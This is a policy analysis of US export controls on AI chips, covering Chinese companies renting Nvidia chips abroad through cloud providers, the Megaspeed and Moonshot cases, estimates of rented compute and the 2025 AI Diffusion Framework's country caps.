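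Tan also argues that the United States can keep threatening to cut off China's cloud access but can carry out the threat only once. Doing so too early would give up future leverage for a small gain and encourage China to replace American technology faster. But Chinese companies that can rent the best chips have less reason to make concessions for permission to buy weaker ones, so bargaining with chip licences would work better if rentals were restricted.

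A rented chip can bring in revenue twice, first from its sale and then from the rent. At the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, an H100 rented around the clock brings in about $43,800 a year, before the cost of electricity and the building. But the rent goes to whoever owns the data centre, and if that is a Malaysian company, the United States earns only the price of the chip. Renting to Chinese customers may not increase chip sales either, because while chips are scarce, a cloud company that turned those customers away could probably rent the same chips to somebody else. Some supporters of cloud controls also count the business that American AI companies can lose to Chinese developers who train on American chips, a loss that RAND leaves out.

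Another argument for rental is that it can give the United States intelligence about foreign customers. Heim and Egan listed access to intelligence as one thing a broad ban would put at risk. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers are technically able to see what their customers run, although they generally say they don't look.

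There is little public evidence that renting out computing power has helped the United States gather intelligence on Chinese AI work. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and the public found out only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A more basic problem is that customers can anticipate surveillance. Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres outside the United States because the US government can collect more information inside the country. The intelligence argument also conflicts with the promise that nobody will read a customer's work. Customer checks alone would show who was renting and how much, which is useful for measuring China's progress. Learning more would depend on customers who either don't suspect surveillance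 or have nowhere else to go.

### Front companies, split orders and resale

Fist pointed out that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford forged documents and a chain of shell companies. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed requiring the names of owners and key staff, and letting officials make spot checks. There are so few customers at that level that investigators could look at each one closely. A $350 million order from an unknown firm with no products would stand out, though a provider might choose to ignore it.

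Heim and Egan's threshold would exempt smaller orders from special checks. For example, it would exempt INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan considers that enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train one. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, INF Tech would need more than a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan intended to exempt such customers because they judged them to pose little risk, but the scheme would therefore leave most renters unexamined.

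A customer could also stay below the threshold by splitting a training run among providers, a tactic banks call "structuring". If three front companies each rented a third of the chips for a 10²⁶ run from a different provider, each provider would see a customer at 33% of the threshold, too low to trigger even the first warning. Heim and Egan doubted that this would work well, because training at this scale needs very fast connections between chips, which usually means a single cluster. Tan takes the possibility more seriously and says that developers can spread frontier training over several data centres.

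Providers could catch structuring by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors share with each other. Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would find a company that signed up with both providers under its own name. It could link three front companies only if the providers had already identified their common owner.

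RAND claims that remote access is harder to pass on than a chip, but in one respect it is easier, because nothing has to cross a border. A permitted customer can run a forbidden customer's job on its own account, and the provider sees only an increase in usage, so leakage is probably harder to detect with rental than with chip sales. It is probably also easier to stop, because a provider can close the account the same day it discovers the resale, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for years.

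### Who owns the data centre

The proposal in RAND's commentary is aimed at hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. They have lawyers, compliance staff and a great deal to lose. Heim and Egan also relied on American dominance of the cloud. They cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide large enough for a big training run, most of which belong to leading American technology companies, though only a minority contain AI chips.

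The rental market has room for many other providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are on the commercial rental market. If only American companies had to check their customers, a Chinese developer could rent from a non-American competitor. Heim and Egan warned that American companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. The 2024 proposal made that easier by exempting the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

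The government also has different powers over data centres at home and abroad, with gaps in both. American surveillance law applies to American providers, but when one of them buys chips for a data centre in Virginia, nothing is exported, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. Chips for a foreign data centre do need an export licence in the countries where the requirement applies, and Tan notes that BIS could use it to control who rents them. But the United States has less access to records abroad and must rely more on what the owner reports. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote access as an export in both places.

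A foreign owner can also lose or sell the hardware, as the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed may have done. Renting through a company like that carries the risks of both disguised access and diversion, while renting from Amazon in Ohio largely removes the risk of diversion. The proposal is much more convincing if the chips stay with a few large American companies, but Chinese customers have mostly rented from other providers.

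The US government would have to supervise the rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing the use of compute over time. BIS already struggles to police hardware, according to government auditors whom Tan cites, so providers would have to do most of the checking. Tan warns that the cost of these checks could lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips, although China currently has few to spare for export.

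### One training run, from order to download

Suppose Heim and Egan's scheme is in force, and a Chinese AI company that is not on the Entity List wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. It goes to an American provider through its Singapore subsidiary. Heim and Egan estimate that this training would take at least 48,000 H100s running for 60 days, assuming 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. At $5 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $350 million.

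An order this large goes through the provider's sales engineers, who discuss the cluster's layout with the customer and so know how many chips it will use, how they connect and when the work will start. The contract covers about 69 million chip-hours, which is close enough to the threshold to require full checks. If the subsidiary discloses its real owners, the provider reports a Chinese parent to the government, and officials can object before any chips start work. If it presents itself as an independent Singapore firm with a hired director, the government may learn only that a little-known company is about to spend $350 million.

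By day 30, the provider has billed about 35 million chip-hours. An H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, as the provider assumes, the run has used just under 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first warning is due. A more cautious provider that counted every chip at full speed would have put the customer over the threshold on day 25. The provider could also undercount. If the customer trains at 8 bits, the chips can work twice as fast, and the run may be nearly complete when the provider thinks it is half done.

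The provider can be fairly confident from the traffic and power use that this is training, but it does not know what the model is learning. The government knows what the provider has reported, plus anything its intelligence agencies have collected.

If officials change their minds on day 30 and order the provider to stop, it can end access the same day. The customer loses the cluster and can resume training only if it finds other chips and has stored a checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained weights) elsewhere. Under the special measures in the 2024 proposal, the provider would not have to act until day 210, five months after the run had finished.

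On day 61, the training run passes 10²⁶ operations and the customer downloads the weights. The provider may notice a large encrypted transfer to Singapore, but it can't see what the file contains or where it goes next. The government can still refuse the customer its next cluster and stop it from running the new model on American machines, but neither the government nor the provider controls the downloaded copy.

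## How Chinese companies have rented American chips

Chinese companies rented Nvidia's best chips abroad for more than two years before the US government restricted the practice in November 2026. No general rule required the checks that Heim and Egan had proposed. Public information about the deals comes from journalists, company filings and anonymous sources, so accounts of even the best-documented deals have gaps.

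| Renter | Chips | Place | Rent and term | Companies in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwells | Jakarta | Not public | Aivres, Indosat |
| Tencent | 5,000 B200s | Osaka | $406 million, three years | Datasection and an unnamed third party |
| Tencent | 10,000 B300s to begin with | Sydney | $800 million, three years | Datasection and an unnamed third party |
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s, planned | Malaysia | Not public | Aivres, Aolani Cloud |
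| Alibaba | Not public | Southeast Asia | About $4.2 billion paid in advance, term not public | Megaspeed and others |

The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100 and which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese companies. One B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

### INF Tech in Jakarta

Nvidia sold the chips for the INF Tech deal to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million, and Indosat had them in place by October 2025. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Having a Chinese user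 lined up made no difference under BIS's headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer and its parent company are based.

INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, an American citizen, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan representatives reportedly attended the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the deal. None of INF Tech, Fudan and Indosat was on the Entity List, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal.

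Nvidia said its compliance staff had cleared its partners before they received any chips. Indosat's chief executive said that all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, face the same regulation. INF Tech said it does no military research. Aivres does not publish its ownership, but some claim that it partly belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted for working with the Chinese military.

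### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent's deal with Datasection, a Tokyo cloud provider, consists of two three-year contracts, according to a report on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. One covers 5,000 B200s in Osaka. The other is for a new data centre in Sydney, which will start with 10,000 of the newer B300s and may grow to tens of thousands. Tan describes the deal as $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider, but only the 5,000 chips in Osaka are B200s.

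The contracts give a rare look at prices. Over three years (26,280 hours), the Osaka rent comes to about $3.09 per chip-hour. Sydney comes to about $3.04 if the contract covers only the first 10,000 chips. Heim and Egan assumed $5 for an H100 in 2023, so Tencent is paying roughly 60% as much for a chip that does 2.5 times the work. The Osaka rent is one and a half times the $272 million Datasection paid for the chips, and the remainder goes towards electricity, the building and profit. These figures show little sign that the export ban made renting expensive.

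The Financial Times reported that Datasection's large customer deals with it through a third party, and that anonymous sources familiar with the arrangement identified the customer as Tencent, according to the technology site Wccftech. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive said "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to the Indian news site Asianet Newsable, which cited a Barron's report.

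A signed contract also doesn't guarantee that the chips will be running on schedule. In April 2026 Datasection warned of delays in Sydney because materials and equipment had arrived late, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*.

### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest single plan with a published chip count. It was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install 36,000 B200s, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Aolani was to buy the chips from Aivres, which also supplied INF Tech's.

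If ByteDance gets all 36,000 chips, it will have about 90,000 H100-equivalents in one country. By Heim and Egan's figures, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days if they form a single cluster. But Aolani said in March 2026 that it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the planned total.

Asia Times recounts a smaller case reported by the Wall Street Journal. Four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold about eight chips each, which makes about 2,400 chips in total. The Journal found no apparent breach of any law.

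ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre. This objection does not seem strong, because a distant customer can send its data once or carry it by plane. One ChinaTalk reader replied that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent capacity in Southeast Asia from several companies, including the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the figure to an unnamed person who also said that such prepayments are common in the industry. At Tencent's rate of about $3 per chip-hour, the money would rent about 53,000 Blackwells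 for three years. This is only a rough guide because Alibaba's prices, chips and terms are not public.

In return for its money, Apex received a claim on some of the providers' assets. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records of an agreement in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computing and network equipment to Apex in case Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations. The agreement dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026. If the equipment includes controlled chips, a Chinese company's subsidiary has a claim on hardware that it would need a licence to buy.

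Unlike in ordinary renting, the customer in an arrangement like this supplies much of the money up front and has a claim on the equipment if the deal fails. The provider keeps legal ownership of the chips and runs the data centre.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and took its present name in March 2023. By that November it was an official Nvidia cloud partner. Investigators want to know whether it only rented chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal, or also sent chips to China, which was not. Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites leaves out about 50,000 of the processors the company reportedly imported.

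US officials have published little about what they found. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected it together with Singaporean police and interviewed its then chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement includes a promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but announces no charges.

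Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when buying servers. The inquiry covers six people linked to the company. In November 2026 Singapore complained that it had received only "limited" help from the United States.

The investment firm Culper Research alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases by sending billions of dollars through Apex. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the report. The pledge that Cheong and Liang found confirms a financial link between the companies but does not show that any chip went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Chinese government denies that the company helped Chinese customers get around the controls.

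On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also listed six other companies, including Apex, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's registered owner, Swiftdata. All seven now need a licence for anything the export rules cover, with a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. According to a Bot Mutiny blog post that goes through the text, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the listing does not say that any diversion took place. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to seek legal remedies (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

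The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Members of Congress had pressed for the blacklisting after press reports about a personal relationship between Megaspeed's former chief executive and Nvidia's chief executive. President Trump defended his commerce secretary's delay as a way to avoid upsetting China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

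That article also describes a dispute over whether the listing can block sales of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that it could, because the chips come from Taiwan and the listing lacks a footnote that earlier listings of AI chip buyers used to cover goods made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that its existing rules for advanced chips already apply to foreign-made ones. That leaves open whether Megaspeed can buy weaker chips that fall outside those rules, a possible gap that Shilov (2026) raises in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. An Entity List entry also restricts only what a company may receive, so it does not remove the chips that Megaspeed already has.

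### Moonshot's dependence on rented chips

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, is smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance and seems to have looked for chips wherever it could get them. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused it of breaking US export rules in building its Kimi K3 model. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

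Kratsios's accusation covers both buying servers, for which Moonshot needed a licence, and renting time on a Thai company's servers, for which it generally did not need one.

In November Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers in China, with about 256 B300 chips in total. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). If they are genuine, the chips were probably smuggled, since Nvidia is not allowed to sell B300s to China. Some Chinese companies that rent compute may therefore be using diverted chips inside China.

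Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). It had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia but dropped it the week the US government announced its rule on rentals, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $3 per chip-hour, $150 million would have rented about 5,700 chips for one year or 1,900 for three.

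Moonshot's own forecast is the best evidence of how much it depends on chips abroad. The company usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If compute alone determined the pace of releases, a doubled interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute comes from abroad. The true share could be quite different, because staff, data and access to the outputs of American models also affect the pace.

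### Rentals inside the United States

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in American data centres. Tan thinks this is probably happening but has found little information about it. He counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services, but says those attempts took place in third countries. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

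Rentals on American soil are probably harder for outsiders to trace than rentals in Malaysia. Chips shipped to Johor pass through customs, and a large order for a little-known Malaysian company attracts attention. Chips for an American data centre leave no such trail, and a Chinese customer may use a small part of a cluster that serves hundreds of others. Public tenders can reveal the customer if it is a state university, but private companies rarely have to publish what they rent.

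### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cassia King estimated in May 2026 that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Her article, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, builds the upper figure by subtraction:

- Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents.
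- Taking away chips sold to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million.
- Taking away what America's leading AI laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
- A final adjustment for Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups together as "Other", brings the total to about 9 million.

The amount subtracted for the laboratories is large because they rent most of their chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. King counted laboratory data centres that opened as late as May 2026, assuming that a company needs three to six months to test chips after receiving them.

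The 9 million figure measures how much compute is for rent. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if no customer outside China rented any, so their actual use must be far below it. King herself calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

The lower figure adds up the rentals by Chinese companies that journalists have confirmed. It would mean that Chinese companies rent about 7% of the compute on the market. King thinks the true amount is probably close to this figure, if the reports are accurate. Such a total would normally be too low, because it leaves out deals that journalists haven't found. But it can also be too high if it counts planned chips as working ones. For example, a tally in March 2026 would have been too high if it had included all of ByteDance's 36,000 B200s.

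The deals with published chip counts account for about a fifth of King's lower figure of 670,000. INF Tech's chips come to about 5,800 H100-equivalents, Tencent's to 37,500 and ByteDance's planned cluster to 90,000, or roughly 133,000 in total. The rest has to come from other arrangements, about which less is public.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because reporters have counted its chips. The widest range is for a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer drew random values from all these ranges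 many times, and the median result was 1,026,000.

According to the same article, Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, counting legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones. Rented compute would add a bit more than half that amount.

King's and Zakaria's estimates are fairly close, but they draw on much of the same press coverage, and the multiplier for undiscovered rentals is a judgement. ChinaTalk also published a check by a second analyst, Nick Corvino, who estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need. His total was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Zakaria's total for owned and rented chips.

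The match is weak evidence about rentals because Corvino's total depends on an assumed usage rate. Corvino calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for the work it does, then assumed that only 20% of its chips are in use at any moment, which multiplies the figure by five. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% were in use and 1.9 million if 30% were, and the lower figure is close to what Zakaria's figures would give with no rentals. Corvino also defined the 20% as a share of the chips China has bought, many of which are in transit or waiting for installation, while companies that pay by the hour have less reason to leave chips idle.

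Nobody outside the cloud industry can make a much better estimate, because only the providers know who rents their chips. King knows of no provider that shares this information with the public or the US government. Each provider knows only its own customers, and it may not know the real user when the chips are rented through a third party, as with Datasection. US intelligence agencies may have a better estimate, but they have not published it.

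It can be impossible to tell who uses even a very large data centre. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates, partly from satellite and drone images, that a campus in Johor has about 584,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as much compute as King's whole lower estimate. Epoch AI could work out the campus's power supply, cost and probable chip types, but not who owns the chips, let alone who rents them.

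### How supervised the market was

The rental market had little of the supervision that Heim and Egan wanted, though providers held most of the information they hoped to use, in contracts, bills and usage records. The US government had no routine way to see these records, so officials learned about INF Tech and Tencent from news reports, unless intelligence agencies had told them earlier.

Heim and Egan's threshold would probably have covered ByteDance's planned cluster and Tencent's first 10,000 chips in Sydney, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under four months. But a scheme limited to American companies would not have applied to Datasection, which is Japanese. Of the arrangements described here, only the Oracle cluster in Johor clearly involved a large American cloud company.

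The contracts also gave providers reasons not to supervise their customers. Datasection bought its Osaka chips on the basis of one customer's contract, and Indosat ordered nothing until INF Tech had signed. Speedmatrix had pledged its equipment to Alibaba's subsidiary. A provider that depends on one customer can lose its business if it turns that customer away, so its own checks are weak protection unless an outsider can inspect them.

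The claim that a government can end rentals quickly held up better. Moonshot gave up its Indonesian deal within days of the new rule, before it had used the chips for a full contract term. Officials could have acted earlier through the conditions on chip licences but seldom did, and by November 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance had trained some of their best models on rented chips.

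## Country tiers: the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025

Companies in Malaysia and Indonesia could rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers partly because the United States put no limit on how many they could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued a week before President Biden left office, would have set a limit. It extended the licence requirement for chips above the main performance threshold to the whole world, then relaxed it by different amounts for different groups of countries.

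The Trump administration dropped the framework two days before most of it was due to apply, so no company had to comply. It is still the most detailed plan the US government has published for rationing AI chips by country.

### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. BIS said it chose these allies because their governments had measures to prevent diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests.

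A company in one of these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as its ultimate parent was also based in the group. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, use them for prohibited purposes or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very large model. If its purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS the certificate.

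The bottom tier was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which includes China. As before, BIS presumed it would deny export licenses for these destinations and for any company headquartered in them, wherever the company operated.

All other countries were in the middle tier. Gayed (2026) counts more than 120 of them in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter. They included Malaysia, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

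### The cap in chips

Each middle-tier country had the same allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, a country could import only about 20,000 of them in three years.

BIS would presume approval for licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. It described the cap as a single total for the three years, although in one passage it planned to add up licences by calendar year, which could be read to mean that the cap reset each January. Chips that had arrived before 13 January 2025 did not count towards the cap.

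A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100%, to nearly 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. Companies that wanted more than the cap allowed could give BIS the names of officials to negotiate with.

BIS said the cap would let middle-tier countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". By Heim and Egan's figures, a country with its whole allowance in one cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. By 2025 the largest American developers were planning far bigger clusters than that.

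The caps were looser in total than the limit for any one country suggests. If 120 countries had each used their full allowance, they would have imported about 6 million H100s, compared with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Most countries would never have come near their limit. The cap mattered in the few places where companies were building very large data centres, such as Johor in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus there has about 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twelve times Malaysia's allowance.

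### Small orders and trusted companies

The cap applied only to chips that needed an ordinary licence. There were two main ways to avoid needing one.

The first was a licence exception for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if neither it nor its parent was in the bottom group. The buyer had to buy directly from the exporter instead of through a distributor, and certify that it would stay within its annual limit. The exporter had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

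The second was to become a validated end user, a company that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the framework divided it into two types.

National validated end users could come from almost any country outside the bottom group. Each had its own allowance in each country where it was approved to build, and the allowance grew over time:

| Period | Maximum TPP per company per country | Approximate number of H100s |
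|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 950 million | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690 million | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,482 million | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
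| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These limits cover all the chips a company has installed, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 the next quarter. BIS set the limits to keep each company about 12 months behind the clusters that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

None of these chips counted towards the country cap, and a country could have several validated companies. Ten such companies could together have held 3.2 million H100s in Malaysia by 2027. The cap of 790 million TPP therefore limited only what a country's unvetted companies could own.

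Universal validated end users had to be based in the top group. The status suited the American hyperscalers because one approval let a company build in any country outside the bottom group. BIS set the limits as shares of a company's total AI computing power instead of fixed amounts. A company could place at most 25% outside the top group and at most 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

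An American company with 1 million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. It would have needed at least four middle-tier countries to place all 250,000. To own the whole 584,000-chip campus in Johor, it would have needed more than 8 million H100s worldwide.

### A data centre in Johor

Imagine a Malaysian company that wants 150,000 H100s in Johor by the middle of 2026, under a framework that took effect as planned.

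In June 2025 it buys its first 1,600 chips through the small-order exception. It needs no licence, but the exporter must notify BIS because of the order's size.

That autumn the company asks to buy another 20,000 H100s. The exporter applies for a licence and attaches a firm purchase order, because BIS doesn't want companies reserving parts of the cap for chips they may never buy. The order comes to 317 million TPP, or 40% of Malaysia's cap. If other Malaysian buyers already have licences for 35,000 H100s, only about 15,000 are left, and BIS refuses the order as it stands. The company can reduce the order, or wait and hope that the Malaysian government negotiates a higher cap.

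It can also apply to become a national validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments then examine its ownership, its security and its dealings with government or military bodies in China and the other D:5 countries. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the conditions include meeting FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services, and following rules on staff and suppliers. Any other company that runs the chips from day to day needs the status too.

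If approval comes in January 2026, the company no longer needs a licence for each order, and its new allowance does not count towards Malaysia's. It can have 120,000 H100s installed by March and reach its target of 150,000 after April, when the limit rises to 170,000. It could then build another cluster of the same size in Indonesia if BIS also approved that site.

The project therefore gets all its chips, but only by letting the US government inspect its business and set its security standards. A company that refuses has to compete with every other unvetted Malaysian buyer for 50,000 H100s over three years.

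### Model weights and rented computing power

To stop customers from training a model on rented chips and taking the weights home, the framework made the weights themselves a controlled export.

A company needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train and its weights were unpublished. BIS would deny licences by default for destinations outside the top group. An exception let companies from top-group countries store their own models in middle-tier countries under certain security conditions.

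The control also covered models trained abroad on chips that fall under US rules. If ByteDance had trained such a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips, it would have needed a licence to copy the weights to Beijing, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces.

The framework had two large exemptions for model weights. BIS didn't control published weights, because it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best model with published weights, since nobody would need to steal it. This threshold would have risen whenever somebody published the weights of a more capable model.

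A Chinese company that trained a large model in Malaysia could have avoided the control by publishing the weights. Chinese developers often publish their weights anyway, so this exemption could have mattered a great deal.

The framework had fewer rules on rented computing power. In 2014 BIS had repeated its view that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The framework did not reverse this view, but it used its controls on chips and model weights to influence some rentals.

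Buyers in the top group had to sign a certificate promising not to rent customers from outside the group enough computing power to train a controlled model. This restriction applied equally to customers from Poland, India and China. It did not rule out renting computing power for smaller training runs or for running a finished model for the public.

BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States, which need no export licence for the chips in their own data centres. If a customer with a parent outside the top group wanted to train a controlled model, they were to treat this as a red flag, because the customer would probably send the model's weights to the parent's country. The provider should ask about the customer's plans and, if necessary, apply for a licence or tell the customer to. A provider that ignored the warning risked helping to break the export rules.

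This partly implemented the checks that Heim and Egan had proposed, but it covered only the largest models and relied on the customer answering honestly about a file that can be sent across the world in half an hour.

### What would have leaked to China

BIS wanted the worldwide licence requirement mainly because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in unrestricted countries. If every large sale needed a licence, officials could review the buyer before the chips shipped. The caps would limit how many chips an unvetted buyer could lose or resell, and give honest companies a reason to apply for vetting.

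The rental deals of 2025 and 2026 went ahead without the framework, so they help show what it would have changed. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta were more than three times the small-order allowance, so Indosat would have needed a licence to buy them. The purchase would also have used about 12% of Indonesia's cap. Officials could have asked who the chips were for and attached conditions to the licence, though BIS might still have approved the sale.

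ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was nearly twice the size of Malaysia's chip cap. Its partner, Aolani Cloud, could have bought the chips only as a validated end user, or if Malaysia had obtained a higher cap and let Aolani use most of it.

Datasection, Tencent's Japanese provider, would have had no cap because Japan was in the top group, but it would have had to sign the certificate. Its Sydney chips could train a controlled model well within Tencent's three-year contract, so renting them to Tencent would probably have broken Datasection's promise. The third party between the two companies could have made the breach hard to notice.

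Small orders look like the framework's weakest point, because the annual limit applied to each buyer and BIS counted only licensed chips towards the country cap. Thirty front companies, each buying the maximum, could have obtained about 51,000 H100s a year, more than their country's three-year allowance. The ban on distributors and the reports to BIS would have made this harder to hide, but BIS would still have had to notice that the companies were connected.

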